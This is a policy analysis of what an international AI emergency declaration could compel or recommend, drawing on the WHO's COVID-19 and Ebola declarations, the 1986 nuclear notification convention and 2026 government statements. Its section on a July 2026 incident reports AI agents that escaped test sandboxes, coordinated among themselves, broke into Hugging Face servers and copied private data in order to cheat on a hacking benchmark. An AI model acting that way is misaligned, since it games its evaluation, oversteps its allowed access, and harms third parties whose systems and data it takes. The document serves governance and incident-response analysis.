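# What an international AI emergency declaration could compel or recommend

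## What an emergency declaration does, and who could issue one for AI

An emergency declaration is a formal finding, by a body with the authority to make it, that an event is an emergency. The best-known international example is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared for COVID-19 in January 2020. Governments have not given any international body the task of declaring an artificial intelligence (AI) emergency or agreed on what would count as one, and nobody has ever declared one. Any claim about what such a declaration would achieve is therefore an inference from other fields and from what governments and companies have already done about AI without one.

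If an international body declared an AI emergency tomorrow, it could probably only recommend action. Legal force would have to come from elsewhere, and there are three possible sources. The UN Security Council can bind every member state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter once it finds a threat to the peace. A new treaty could bind the states that ratify it. A national authority can act under its own law, and this is the only one of the three routes already used for AI. In June 2026, for example, a US government order took two models offline worldwide.

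### Declaring, recommending and ordering

Finding that an emergency exists, recommending a response and ordering one are separate acts. Within one country, the same official may perform all three, as when a governor finds that a flood is an emergency, advises people to leave and closes the roads. Internationally, a body may have the power to perform some of these acts but not others. A finding puts an official judgement on record and may start procedures under other rules, but by itself it need not oblige anyone to do anything. A recommendation is advice that states may lawfully decline to follow. An order creates a legal duty to carry it out, under a treaty, a Security Council decision or national law. The WHO can make findings and recommendations, but has little power over a government's response beyond that. The Security Council could in principle do all three. A national regulator often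 needs no declared emergency to give an order, so the drastic measures that people associate with a declaration can be imposed without one.

A declaration's effect also depends on whom it addresses. Treaties and Security Council decisions create duties for states, while a company answers to the law of the countries where it is based, runs its data centres or sells its services. An international body that wanted OpenAI or Anthropic to stop a training run would therefore normally have to go through the US government. That government would have to accept the obligation or advice, find a power in its own law to give the company an order, and then use it. Even a willing government may well lack that power. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) go further in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that governments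 lack the legal authority, staff and computing power to evaluate a developer's models independently or to compel disclosure. That is too sweeping for the EU and China, which hold standing powers over models, but the concern is fair for many other countries.

The measures themselves fall into three families. They mostly concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

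- A training pause is a temporary stop to some or all of the computation that creates or improves a model. A developer might halt work on its next model for a month while investigators find out how the current one got out of its test environment.
- A deployment restriction limits who may use a finished model, for what, or at all. A company might close a model to the public and leave it open to a few vetted security researchers.
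- Information sharing can be as simple as a developer telling governments, within hours, that its software agents have broken into another firm's servers, and handing over the logs.

These measures differ in who could impose them and who could check compliance. Any country can restrict the use of a model on its own territory, and customers notice at once when a service disappears. Only the few governments that host the companies and data centres concerned could impose a training pause. Hardly anyone outside the company can see whether the computation has stopped. Information sharing depends on the honesty and speed of whoever holds the information, usually the developer.

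### What would count as an AI emergency

Declaring an AI emergency would first require a definition of one. Jon Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* proposes defining it as an extraordinary event, caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risks severe harm across borders on a scale that "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". The essay probably first appeared in TIME, since the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, where Truby holds a UNESCO chair, describes a later piece as his second TIME op-ed in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*.

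Truby adds that the definition should cover events in which AI involvement is only suspected, or is one of several plausible causes. This addition matters more than any of the four parts. He argues that an AI emergency would at first look like an ordinary outage or security failure (card payments fail, ambulances drive to the wrong address), and that investigators might take weeks to establish that an AI system had played a material role, if they ever did. Officials who waited for forensic certainty would miss the hours in which a response could still help.

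Declaring an emergency on suspicion that AI is involved would cause false alarms. Almost any large outage could involve AI somewhere, and more of them will as companies build it into their systems. Truby proposes a common set of triggers and a severity scale, with criteria for when suspicion is credible, but he does not write out the criteria, which are the hard part. Suspicion would probably be enough for a recommendation but often not for an order. Advising power companies to run their grids by hand for a day does modest damage if AI turns out not to be the cause. A court would want to examine a legal order to withdraw a model because it might be involved, if millions of people use that model at work.

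The capacity test also has a problem, because countries differ enormously in what they can cope with. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, has cited World Bank figures that put the number of incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The US might routinely handle an attack that would paralyse a small island state. On a strict reading of Truby's definition, that attack would not be an emergency, because some country could have handled it. On a looser reading, which considers only the affected country's capacity, far more incidents would qualify than he seems to want, since he expects most never to reach the threshold.

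Truby builds what he calls a playbook around the definition. Besides the triggers, it would name a global co-ordinator who can convene governments quickly. It would link incident reporting systems so that countries and companies could exchange essential facts in minutes, and include authenticated messages over analogue channels such as radio in case nobody trusts the digital ones. It would also list continuity and containment measures. His examples are slowing down high-risk AI services, which is a deployment restriction, and switching critical infrastructure to manual control, which falls on the operators of grids and hospitals rather than on AI companies. He gives no example of a training pause, which makes sense for an event already under way, where the danger lies in systems that people are using, but would make less sense if the danger were a model still in training.

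Truby wants the UN to host all this, partly because an emergency would cross alliance lines and partly to give countries without advanced AI somewhere to turn for technical help. He does not want a new agency. He argues that governments already have the legal tools and only need to agree how and when to use them. His precedents are the WHO's health regulations, the treaties that require states to notify others of a nuclear accident, agreements that remove barriers to emergency satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions with 24-hour contact points. These are useful, and the nuclear treaties show that a duty to share information can be binding. But they are rules for alerting, convening and helping. None of them provides a power to make a private company switch off a product, so the claim that the tools exist holds for two of the three acts and is doubtful for ordering. Truby partly concedes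 this when he asks each country to review whether its own emergency powers cover AI infrastructure.

### Drafting the agreement before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about politics. They think binding international rules for frontier AI are nearly impossible at present because the US will not constrain an industry it leads, and China cannot accept inspectors near its models' weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). A crisis might briefly change that. Whoever had a finished text ready would then shape the outcome, and everyone else would have to accept it.

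Wilkinson and colleagues use WannaCry, a program that encrypted computers and demanded ransom in May 2017, as a cautionary example. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its own cyber response afterwards, but very little followed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Both would be largely missing in an AI incident today.

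They therefore propose "off-the-shelf" treaties, which governments draft in calm conditions and keep until they need them. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had a full draft years before a deal was politically possible, so states could agree quickly once it was. For AI, states would have to settle the treaty's scope, main duties and wording beforehand, divide it into modules so that they could activate the parts that fit the crisis, and rely where possible on existing enforcement mechanisms. They could also agree on red lines in advance. For instance, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon might trigger a duty to report.

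The Kigali comparison makes the idea look somewhat easier than it is. Kigali amended the Montreal Protocol, which had been running for decades with its own institutions, whereas AI has no parent treaty to amend. There is also a tension in the proposal. Its first condition includes agreement, at least in general terms, on compliance and enforcement, but the later argument for drafting early is that states can postpone the difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the treaty enters into force. Whether a text can compel states or only recommend action depends on how those questions are answered. A draft that leaves them open would usefully save time on vocabulary and procedure, but the hardest negotiation would still take place during the crisis.

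The second half of the proposal concerns national law. Each government should prepare contingency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. It could then demand data quickly, impose temporary operational restrictions and open international channels, for example through Interpol. Wilkinson and colleagues insist on judicial boundaries, scrutiny and strict transparency, because a power built for speed is easy to misuse. Automatic activation also limits misuse to some extent, since a minister cannot invent the emergency. But it is hard to reconcile with Truby's wish to act on suspicion. A set number of infected machines can serve as an automatic trigger, but an official has to judge whether AI is credibly suspected, and a company will contest that judgement.

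Their own evidence gives reason to doubt that preparation is enough. COVID-19 was large and urgent, yet it led to few lasting international arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues blame weak institutions, national self-interest and quarrels over the origin of the virus, and conclude that crises with contested causes are the least likely to produce such arrangements. An AI emergency of the kind Truby describes, in which AI is one of several suspected causes, would be such a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues expect globally agreed, binding action on autonomous systems to be "decades away at best", so they urge companies to voluntarily build kill switches, which are tools that shut down or pause a system in use.

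### Where governments stand

Governments have so far stayed at the mild end of this range. On 21 September 2026, in the week of the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders issued a joint statement, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some reports, including one by the Greek outlet Infocom, described it as a declaration by 22 countries, but the signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president signed, as did both Finland's president and its prime minister. Gill put the total at 32 states and the Commission by November.

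The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and set up "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the closest any large group of governments has come to an international alarm for AI, but it still falls some way short. Convening governments is less than declaring an emergency, and the proposed trigger is a model's capabilities, so a serious accident with an older, weaker model would not set it off. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

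It contains no call for a pause either. According to Infocom, which drew on Politico's interview with the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, the organisers decided not to ask for a slowdown. Stubb hopes to bring in the US and China, neither of which signed, and a demand to stop training would presumably have made that harder. He would personally like a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency but left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN.

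A second text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), followed in Paris on 9 November, with nine heads of state or government and nine companies as its first signatories. Companies could join without going through their states, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not. The developers committed to having mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". The declaration gives nobody outside the company a right to order a shutdown, and it names no event that would oblige the developers to carry one out. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but agree only on the value of strengthening existing reporting and on "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

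Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which produced no negotiated outcome, as the organisers had planned. UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed the meeting on 23 November by calling on member states "to begin discussions" on a multilateral risk management framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In his address he had gone further and asked states to develop the framework "within the next year", with independent oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. Gill had already explained that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would cover shared testing methods, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* adds the reporting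 of serious incidents across borders. The newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and Guterres will not be in office to press for one after the end of December.

All three texts include incident reporting, but none includes a power to declare an emergency. The reporting could still be limited. According to the summary in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres spoke in his opening speech at Bridgetown of sharing lessons from serious incidents. Governments do that afterwards, whereas anyone declaring an emergency would need the facts while the incident is still going on.

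The firmer proposals in Bridgetown relied on access to markets. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that market access should be conditional on agreement to the Paris principles. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted purchase contracts to require an off switch that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. Such a switch would protect Barbados without stopping the models elsewhere.

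## The WHO's COVID-19 declaration of January 2020

The International Health Regulations are a treaty under which 196 countries report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO and receive its advice on how to respond. Under the treaty, the WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), defined as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. Truby's proposed definition of an AI emergency closely resembles this one. The January 2020 declaration is a useful test of this kind of declaration because the danger was real and almost every government was paying attention.

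### The decision of 30 January

The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) after hearing from a committee of outside experts. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), Chinese officials reported 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths to the committee on 30 January. WHO staff counted another 83 cases in 18 other countries, three of which had person-to-person transmission. A week earlier, the committee had been divided and had advised on two consecutive days that the outbreak was not yet a PHEIC. It now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency and issued the committee's advice as temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them.

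The Director-General must consult the state where an outbreak is happening but can declare an emergency without its consent, so China had no veto. This may be the most attractive part of the design for AI, since the US could otherwise block any alarm about an American model. The WHO still needed China's data, though, and the committee worded its statement accordingly, asking the world to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". An AI body that depended on a developer for its evidence would probably word its statements just as diplomatically.

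The recommendations were mostly ordinary public health measures. China was to keep sharing case data, look for the animal source and screen departing passengers at airports and ports. All other countries were to look for cases, isolate patients, trace their contacts and send the WHO full data. The wording on travel was oddly weak. The committee did "not recommend any travel or trade restriction" given what it knew so far. Most people read that as advice against restrictions, but a government could also read it as simply not advising them. The WHO was blunter about Ebola in 2026, in advice circulated by PAHO (2026), its regional office for the Americas: "No country should close its borders or impose restrictions on travel or trade".

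### How many states restricted travel anyway

By 27 February 2020, four weeks after the declaration, 41 states had officially reported measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, according to a situation report from the WHO (2020). Such measures refuse people or goods entry or departure, or delay them for more than 24 hours, so airport temperature checks do not count. The WHO's travel advice gave the number as 38 on the same date. By 9 March the number had reached 45, and many governments were restricting arrivals from countries other than China, according to a later situation report from the WHO (2020). Those 45 states made up between a fifth and a quarter of the treaty's members, but the true share was probably higher because the counts include only governments that reported their own measures.

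Some of those governments may have had good reasons. In its travel advice of late February, the WHO still held that bans usually fail to keep a disease out and can do serious economic damage. But it accepted that a short restriction could give a country a few days to prepare, provided that the government had assessed the risk carefully and kept the measure proportionate. An excess measure, meaning a national restriction that goes beyond the international advice, can therefore be sensible. A government that blocked a foreign AI service for a week while its hospitals patched their software might have an equally good case.

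Much the same happened in May 2026, when Tedros declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The US, which had left the WHO earlier in the year, had restricted entry by the next day, according to HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026). Canada had done the same by the end of the month, according to Tasamba's *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). Both countries also suspended visas for residents of South Sudan, which the declaration did not name. Rwanda turned away foreigners who had travelled through Congo in the previous 30 days. Uganda, itself a target of the bans, limited travel from Congo.

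National authorities, not the declaration, gave these restrictions their legal force. IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026) reports that the American restrictions rested on an order from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The declaration may have prompted that order.

Tedros objected that bans discourage countries from reporting cases. On a visit to Kampala in June, he argued that Uganda had been open about its outbreak and that continued restrictions were hurting its economy while doing little to stop the disease, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported. This objection applies to AI better than the argument about whether bans work. A developer that expects to lose its foreign customers after its first honest report has a reason to delay the report, and its home government has a reason to help it do so.

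### Which parts of the Regulations bind

The temporary recommendations are not legally binding, but the Regulations do impose legal duties, most of which concern information. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may amount to a PHEIC, and must then keep sharing what it knows.

Article 43 of the International Health Regulations requires national health measures to be supported by science, proportionate to the risk and compliant with any specific WHO guidance, as Think Global Health explained in its tracker of restrictions on travel from China. A state whose additional measure significantly interferes with traffic must send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours of imposing it. The WHO reviews the reasons, may ask the state to reconsider, and must pass the information on to the other members. In 2020 it shared this information weekly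 through a secure website and in two circular letters in February.

A recommendation can have some legal effect without being binding. A government may ignore it, but if it then closes its border, it must explain why to other governments, which can judge the explanation against the recommendation. Article 43 goes further than requiring reasons and forbids travel bans that have no scientific basis. But if a government imposes such a ban, the WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot penalize it for refusing.

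### The pandemic emergency tier

In January 2020 the committee also asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, between a PHEIC and no PHEIC. Its split the week before had shown why one might help. In June 2024 states instead amended the Regulations to add a higher tier, the pandemic emergency, which has been in force since September 2025.

A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions. The disease is spreading widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is likely to. It causes or threatens substantial social or economic disruption. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society. Truby's test for an AI emergency, that it must exceed any single country's capacity to cope, is closer to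 this definition than to that of an ordinary PHEIC. If an AI body adopted his test as its only level of emergency, it could not declare one in the uncertain early hours that worry him most.

The new tier, the pandemic emergency, created no power to give orders. It is a kind of PHEIC, and the amendments do not "in any way change the non-binding character" of the Director-General's recommendations in a PHEIC, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the amendments the most significant reform of the Regulations since states adopted them after the SARS outbreak. That may well be right about their principles, which now expressly include equity and solidarity.

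The Ebola outbreak of 2026 was an early test of the amended rules. Tedros determined that it was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, as WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records. He also reversed the order of January 2020, making his determination on 17 May and convening the committee two days later. The formal recommendations followed on 22 May, but he had attached provisional advice to the first announcement (WHO, 2026). An AI body would want to copy this, because five days is a long time in a cyberattack and an official who can raise the alarm before consulting a committee avoids that delay.

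Amendments to the Regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. This creates binding law far more quickly than a treaty that each state has to ratify, but it also makes refusal easy. The US sent the most consequential rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad (2025). The Trump administration had already begun to withdraw from the WHO, but the State Department believed the amendments would bind the country despite the withdrawal.

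The US started the process in January 2022 by proposing a package of changes, and President Biden's secretary of state later welcomed the result. Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) reports that the next administration's health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the changes could interfere with America's right to make its own health policy. Tedros replied that the text was clear about sovereignty and that the WHO cannot decide on lockdowns. He had the stronger legal argument, since the text gave nobody the power to order measures such as school closures, but the US still rejected it. An AI alarm of the same design would probably meet the same objection, and the absence of the US would weaken it much more, because the US hosts most of the leading AI developers.

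### Is an alarm without force useless?

When the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, it advised against travel restrictions, but dozens of states imposed them. National policies varied widely, from Sweden's reliance on voluntary measures to China's attempt to eliminate the virus by mass testing and quarantine. The Ebola declaration did not contain that outbreak. Six months later, officials had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to the WHO (2026).

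The Ebola figures are weak evidence that emergency declarations are useless. There was no approved vaccine for this strain, and a power to give orders would not have supplied one. Eastern Congo was also insecure, and nobody can say how the outbreak would have gone without a declaration. The travel bans are better evidence, but they show only that advice does not restrain a frightened government.

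An emergency declaration is still useful because it gives governments a common reference. Uganda could answer the travel bans by citing published advice from a body to which nearly every country belongs, and Tedros could ask governments to lift the bans on that basis. Without the advice, there would have been no agreed standard for calling the bans excessive, and Uganda would have had to argue separately with each government that imposed one.

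The claim that a declaration releases money is the weakest part of the defence. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) says that a declaration allows governments and agencies to step up funding, among other things, but a PHEIC obliges nobody to pay. The 2024 amendments did set up a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, but it supports preparation rather than serving as an emergency fund. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*, it is meant to make better use of money for the basic capacities that the Regulations require, such as surveillance. For AI, preparation might well be the better use of the money, given how few incident response teams poor countries have.

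The Regulations did best at making governments' restrictions visible, though only partly. Forty-five governments explained their measures to the WHO, and other governments could read the explanations on a secure website. The public had to rely on trackers such as Think Global Health's. The number of restrictions rose despite this visibility. The declaration seems to have made the response easier to see and debate, but to have done little to control it. An AI declaration on the same model would probably have a similar effect on measures that go beyond its recommendations. It might do more for the measures it recommends, because a few companies could carry out most of them.

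### Moving the design to AI

Most parts of the health system have an AI counterpart, but nearly every one runs into trouble.

| Health measure | AI counterpart | What breaks in the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A state notifies the WHO of a dangerous event within 24 hours | A state notifies an AI body of a serious incident | The developer holds the evidence, and its government may know nothing until the developer reports |
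| The Director-General declares an emergency on expert advice | The head of an AI body does the same | Experts would often need the developer's permission to examine the model |
| China screens departing passengers | The host state tests a model before it goes abroad | An online service reaches every country at once and passes no border post |
| Isolation and contact tracing | Suspending the model and tracing the systems it entered | This works for a model on the developer's servers but not for copies that anyone can download |
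| Sharing the virus's genetic sequence | Sharing logs, attack methods or model weights | Logs hold trade secrets, and the weights would hand over the dangerous system itself |
| Advice against travel and trade restrictions | Advice against service bans and chip embargoes | Blocking a service may really reduce exposure, so the advice is harder to defend |
| Reasons for excess measures within 48 hours | The same duty for bans and embargoes | Governments may claim that their reasons are secret |

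The table omits a training pause because none of the January 2020 recommendations resembles one. They dealt with a virus that was already circulating. The nearest equivalent to a pause would be a halt to risky laboratory experiments, which a PHEIC is not designed to bring about.

A further problem is that only states can join the Regulations. The EU is not a party, as an EU decision on the amendments notes, and has to act through its member states. An AI treaty that copied this rule would exclude both the companies that run the models and the European Commission, which already has powers over those companies.

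A deeper difference is that no one can switch off a pathogen. Containing one means changing the behaviour of millions of people, so the WHO has to appeal to every government. A hosted AI model, which runs on its developer's own servers and which customers reach over the internet, has an owner who can end most people's access within hours. A non-binding recommendation should therefore be more powerful in AI than in health, because only one company has to follow it, rather than 196 governments. The owner's control also weakens the case for an AI equivalent of a travel ban, since other countries do not need to keep out a model that its owner has withdrawn.

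This advantage has limits. Open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, are more like the pathogen, because nobody can recall the copies once they are in circulation. The same is true of stolen weights. Switching off a hosted model also does not undo what it has already done, such as stealing passwords or gaining hidden access to other people's machines. And unlike a virus, a model has an owner, who can resist a pause by hiring lawyers or telling the government that it would help a foreign competitor.

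The second difference makes matters worse. The state where an outbreak occurs rarely controls the world's supply of the cure. China was a partial exception in 2020 because it made a large share of the world's face masks, but all that other countries needed from Congo in 2026 was samples of the virus. Talks on a separate pandemic agreement have stalled over what countries should receive for sharing such samples. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reported, after the talks failed again in May 2026, that richer countries want rapid access to samples and genetic data, while developing countries want an enforceable promise of the resulting vaccines in return. Governments now aim to finish the agreement's annex on this exchange by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

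The state where an AI emergency starts may control most of the technology involved. The US hosts many of the leading models, and its companies design most of the advanced chips and run much of the cloud computing on which other countries depend. In a health emergency, the source state risks being shut out by other countries, which lose little by doing so. In an AI emergency, the source state could shut others out by withholding chips or services in the name of containing the threat, and countries that retaliated would harm themselves. If Barbados cut off an American model during an attack, it might lose the tool its own security staff were using to find the intruder.

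## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company where AI developers share models and datasets. (An agent is a model that can run commands and use software by itself.) Both companies later published accounts. OpenAI's is detailed enough to examine, date by date, what an emergency declaration could have recommended and whether it would have helped.

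### The attack and who knew about it

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, but some got out, went online and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into its systems with the help of access keys left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 servers and copied private data and four private code repositories, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, played a smaller part, running without the public version's safeguards.

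The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. The break-in did not improve their scores. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, published their own investigation the same day as OpenAI's report. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

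Hugging Face, which noticed the attack first, announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion "end to end", and promised to contact anyone affected. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but did not know which model was behind them. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement as a crime by persons unknown, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

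OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI staff to examine the company's own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the keys after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an internal OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

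OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

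### Which delays a duty to notify would have shortened

A rule like the WHO's, requiring AI companies to report a serious incident to some central body within 24 hours, would have affected some of the delays much more than others.

| Interval | What happened | Likely effect of a duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 5 July, 40 days | One team saw agents communicating and going online, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp this | Shorter only if the duty covered escapes that had harmed nobody outside the company |
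| 27 June to 5 July, 8 days | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue | The same |
| 5 to 11 July, 6 days | OpenAI made repairs, told JFrog and restarted testing | A notice would not have stopped the restart, but an outside expert might have questioned it |
| 13 to 16 July, 3 days | Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion and prepared its disclosure | Shorter by perhaps two days |
| 16 to 20 July, 4 days | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its own had | Probably much shorter if the notice had included the name of the OpenAI server |
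| 21 July to 26 August, 36 days | OpenAI investigated and gave occasional updates before its full report | Earlier facts, if the duty required regular updates |

The clearest gain would have been in the four days after 16 July, when a central body could have sent Hugging Face's technical evidence to every large developer and asked each to look for a match. OpenAI would probably have recognised its own server within hours. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the server's name and thought it worth including, which is unclear from its disclosure.

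But the attack was over by then. The delays that mattered for preventing it came earlier, when people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem but nobody had put them together. A duty to notify does much less about this kind of failure than about concealment, because a company cannot report what it has not understood. It might still help indirectly, since staff who know that an escape must be reported have a reason to tell their managers instead of treating it as an odd result in one test.

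A duty that covered near misses would also produce a great many notices. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If an international body had received all of those notices, plus one for every escape that reached no one outside the company, it would have needed a sizeable staff just to read them. A sensible rule would probably require a public alarm for harm outside the company and a confidential report for an escape caught in time.

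### What the nuclear convention requires

The closest legal model for such a duty is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on the subject in 1985. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to draft texts before a crisis.

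The duty applies when an accident at a nuclear facility or in a related activity releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. The state responsible must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", but the convention sets no limit in hours.

It is more specific about what a notice must contain. A notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the cause as far as it is known and how the accident may develop. It must also describe the release and its likely spread over time, the weather, the results of environmental measurements and the off-site protective measures taken or planned. The state must update the notice as it learns more and promptly answer questions from affected countries.

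Most of this would also work for AI. An AI notice would cover when the agents got out, which model they ran on, which safeguards were off, whose systems they reached, what they copied and whether any of them were still running. OpenAI could have supplied a rough version on 20 July, but it would have needed correcting, so the duty to supplement matters. In July the company publicly described the second model as an even more capable pre-release model, according to Axios. By 26 August OpenAI was describing it as a research prototype it had never meant to release. A government reading the first description might well have expected a dangerous product within weeks.

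The method of escape is the difficult item to disclose, because a full description could teach others to repeat it. The convention partly addresses this problem by allowing a state to provide information in confidence, which restricts its further use. An AI notice could similarly name the affected product publicly and reserve the technical details for the product's maker and other developers.

The convention's gaps would be worse in AI than they are for reactors.

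The trigger depends on whether an incident crosses a border. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so an AI convention with the same wording might not have covered the July attack. A lawyer could argue that it would have, because Hugging Face has users worldwide and the agents took access keys from its servers in four cloud regions. Nobody should have to settle that question on the first day of an emergency.

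The duty falls on the state. A nuclear plant has a licence and a regulator that knows the building, whereas a government with no AI reporting law would depend on the developer to come forward. (The EU has such a law for the most capable models.)

The convention also does not define how serious a release must be to trigger the duty to report it. The state where the accident happens makes that judgement, and it can opt out of compulsory dispute settlement when it joins. Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside that duty, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report them voluntarily. Governments would almost certainly want the same exemption for military AI, and outsiders would be least likely to notice an escape from a secret programme.

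AI has no equivalent of the Swedish instruments. Anyone with the right equipment can measure radioactive fallout, so a government that hides a large accident knows that its neighbours will probably find out. In July, Hugging Face had the skill to detect the attacking agents from its logs, but a small hospital might have noticed nothing.

### The US-China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI alert system when they met at the White House in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest public account of it in prepared remarks in New York on 10 November, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The channel is part of a wider dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's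 term for advanced AI. The dialogue is meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

The channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This is wider than the nuclear convention in one respect, because coverage depends on whose model caused the incident. An American model that attacked an American company could qualify even if the attack had no effect abroad. The July attack could therefore have qualified if Washington had thought it serious enough, though Washington might not have wanted to tell Beijing that an American model could carry out such an attack.

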